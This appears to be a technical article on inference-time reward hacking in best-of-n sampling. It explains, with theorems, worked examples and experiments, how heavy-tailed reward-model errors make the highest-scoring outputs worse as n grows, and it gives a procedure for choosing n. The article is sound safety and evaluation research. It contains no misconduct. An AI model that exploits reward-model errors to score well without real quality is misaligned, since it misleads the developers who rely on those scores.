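If the measured reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both standard normal, each contributes half of the measured reward on average. Best-of-16 then raises the measured reward by 2.50 and true quality by 1.25. With a million outputs, the gains are 6.88 and 3.44. Quality keeps rising with n, but the measured reward of the chosen output overstates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the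 item's value.

Now suppose quality is standard normal but the error exceeds t with probability t^(−2) for large t. Quality exceeds 10 with probability 8 × 10^(−24), while the error exceeds 10 with probability 1%. Almost every output that scores far above 10 does so because of a large error, and its quality is no better than average.

Kwa and colleagues proved general versions of both cases in 2024. They considered outputs whose measured reward exceeds a rising threshold, which is slightly different from best-of-n.

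- If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of these outputs grows without limit.
- If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, their average quality returns to that of the base model.

In an intermediate case, with standard normal quality and an exponential error of mean 1, the average quality levels off at 1. To eliminate the gain, the error's tail must therefore be heavier than exponential, not just heavier than the tail of quality.

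Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one of which, Starling 7B, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. Their measurements mostly suggest that reward-model scores are not heavy-tailed, although Zhang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that they are. The measurements don't settle the question, because a sample of 16,000 contains almost no information about the one-in-a-million scores that matter for large n. Each score is also the sum of quality and error, so the tail of the scores doesn't directly reveal the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues add that their theorems about selection require error to be independent of quality, which is probably not true of real errors.

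A limit on the reward model's error would give a guarantee without any assumption about tails. If the reward model is never wrong by more than e, the true gain and the measured gain differ by at most 2e times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Mroueh uses this to limit the true gain from above, but the same calculation also limits it from below. For n = 16 the distance is at most 0.78, so a measured gain of 2.5 with e = 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 1.7. Few developers could establish such a limit on the error for every possible output.

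### Results for a finite number of samples

Limits as the threshold rises don't show what happens at n = 16 or n = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a formula that is exact for every n. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile u. Since the chosen output's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), its average quality is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

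The formula requires independent outputs for each prompt and scores without ties. It depends only on how the reward model ranks outputs, not on the units of the scores.

If higher-scoring outputs are better on average at every quantile, neither Q nor V(n) ever falls. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same (or falls from the start), so an operator can safely stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help.

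V(n) can have more than one turning point even when quality is bounded and non-negative, contrary to what Khalaf and colleagues claim. Suppose an output is correct exactly when its score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Then the chosen output is correct with probability V(n) = 0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n, which is 40% at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. An operator who stopped at the first peak would choose n = 3, and one who tested only n = 1 and n = 45 would conclude that selection is harmful.

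To explain when Q starts to fall, Gui and colleagues assume that quality lies between fixed limits and that the error is independent of it. For example, half of the outputs might be correct, with quality 1, and the rest wrong, with quality 0. The table gives the probability that an output with a given score is correct, for three error distributions.

| Error | Score 2 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
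| Standard normal | 82% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

A correct output scores 10 if its error is 9, and a wrong one scores 10 if its error is 10. A normal error is far more likely to be 9 than 10. With a Laplace error, the ratio of the two likelihoods is always e, so the probability that a high-scoring output is correct stays at 73%. With a Student error, whose tail follows a power law, the ratio approaches 1 as the score rises, and the score eventually gives no information about correctness. About one output in 800 then scores above 10 and one in 900,000 scores above 100, so the loss becomes severe only when n is large.

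The result for normal errors depends on the error varying equally for good and bad outputs. Suppose the error has standard deviation 1 for correct outputs and 2 for wrong ones. An output that scores 2 then has a 67% chance of being correct, but one that scores above 2.85 is more likely wrong. At a score of 10, the chance of being correct is about one in a trillion. As n grows, best-of-n becomes worse than picking at random. A reward model trained mostly on good answers might well have this weakness, since its scores for strange, bad answers could vary more.

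A test at small n can't rule out such a turn at larger n. If two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores, and quality lies between 0 and 1, their values of V(n) differ by at most 1−(1−δ)^n. For δ = 10^-4, this bound is 0.16 percentage points at n = 16 and 63 points at n = 10,000.

### What the experiments found

Gui and colleagues first simulated rewards with known errors, for n up to 512. With quality distributed uniformly between its limits, normal errors caused no decline in the selected output's quality as n grew. Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom caused a decline at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

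In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and to each of a set of easier ones, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n increased. When they were given only the answer, one model's accuracy on the 500 problems peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by n = 256 (95% interval: 3.2 to 8.8). This decline largely disappeared when a placeholder replaced the question, so the changed input format may have contributed to it.

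A third test used public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt were correct less often than the average answer. With one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy at every n above 1, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points at n = 32. One of these three was a Starling 7B model, like the one whose scores had looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues.

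The spread of the top scores poorly predicted which combinations would benefit from a smaller n. The correctness of the top answers predicted this very well, but so did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking pairs of answers, and the two couldn't be separated with this data. Choosing a limit on n using half of the prompts raised accuracy on the other half by 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points over all 65. Soft best-of-n, which favours high scores but doesn't always take the highest, did about as well.

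Another remedy is to lower the scores of unusual responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward for poor predictions, which indicate an unusual response. In its experiments, the quality of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the penalised version kept improving. The penalty can't correct reward errors on responses that look typical.

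### Choosing n

An operator can choose n from a single pool of labelled outputs, as follows.

1. Draw K outputs for each of several hundred prompts like those in deployment, and score them with the reward model. Label their quality by a method that doesn't share the reward model's errors, such as running the code, comparing with known answers or asking people.
2. Estimate both tails. On a logarithmic scale, plot the share of good outputs that score above each level, and do the same for bad outputs. If the curve for bad outputs falls more slowly at the top, a large n will eventually favour them.
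3. Check the highest-ranked outputs separately, since best-of-n depends mostly on the top 1/n of scores. With K = 256 and n = 64, these are the top four for each prompt. If they are worse than the average output, n is probably too large.
4. Calculate average quality for each n up to K. Number each prompt's outputs from the lowest score to the highest. The j-th is the best of n outputs drawn from the pool with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(K, n), so weight its quality by this number and add up. Then average over prompts.
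5. Choose the smallest n beyond which quality stops rising by more than the sampling error, or by enough to justify the cost. Confirm the choice on prompts that played no part in it.

Suppose a prompt has four outputs which, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the chosen output is correct half the time, the same as with no selection. For n = 3 it is correct a quarter of the time, and for n = 4 it is never correct. If other prompts showed the same pattern, the operator should use n = 1.

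The pool provides no evidence about values of n above K, even if quality is still rising at K. The best n can depend on the reward model, the base model and the type of task, so the operator should repeat the procedure when any of them changes.

A few hundred prompts are enough to find where average quality flattens, but too few to confirm that rare failures remain rare, so the operator still needs the np bound or a much larger test of chosen outputs. This is another reason to keep n small. If rewards are normally distributed, going from n = 16 to n = 64 raises the gain in quality by about a third but quadruples the upper bound on the failure probability.
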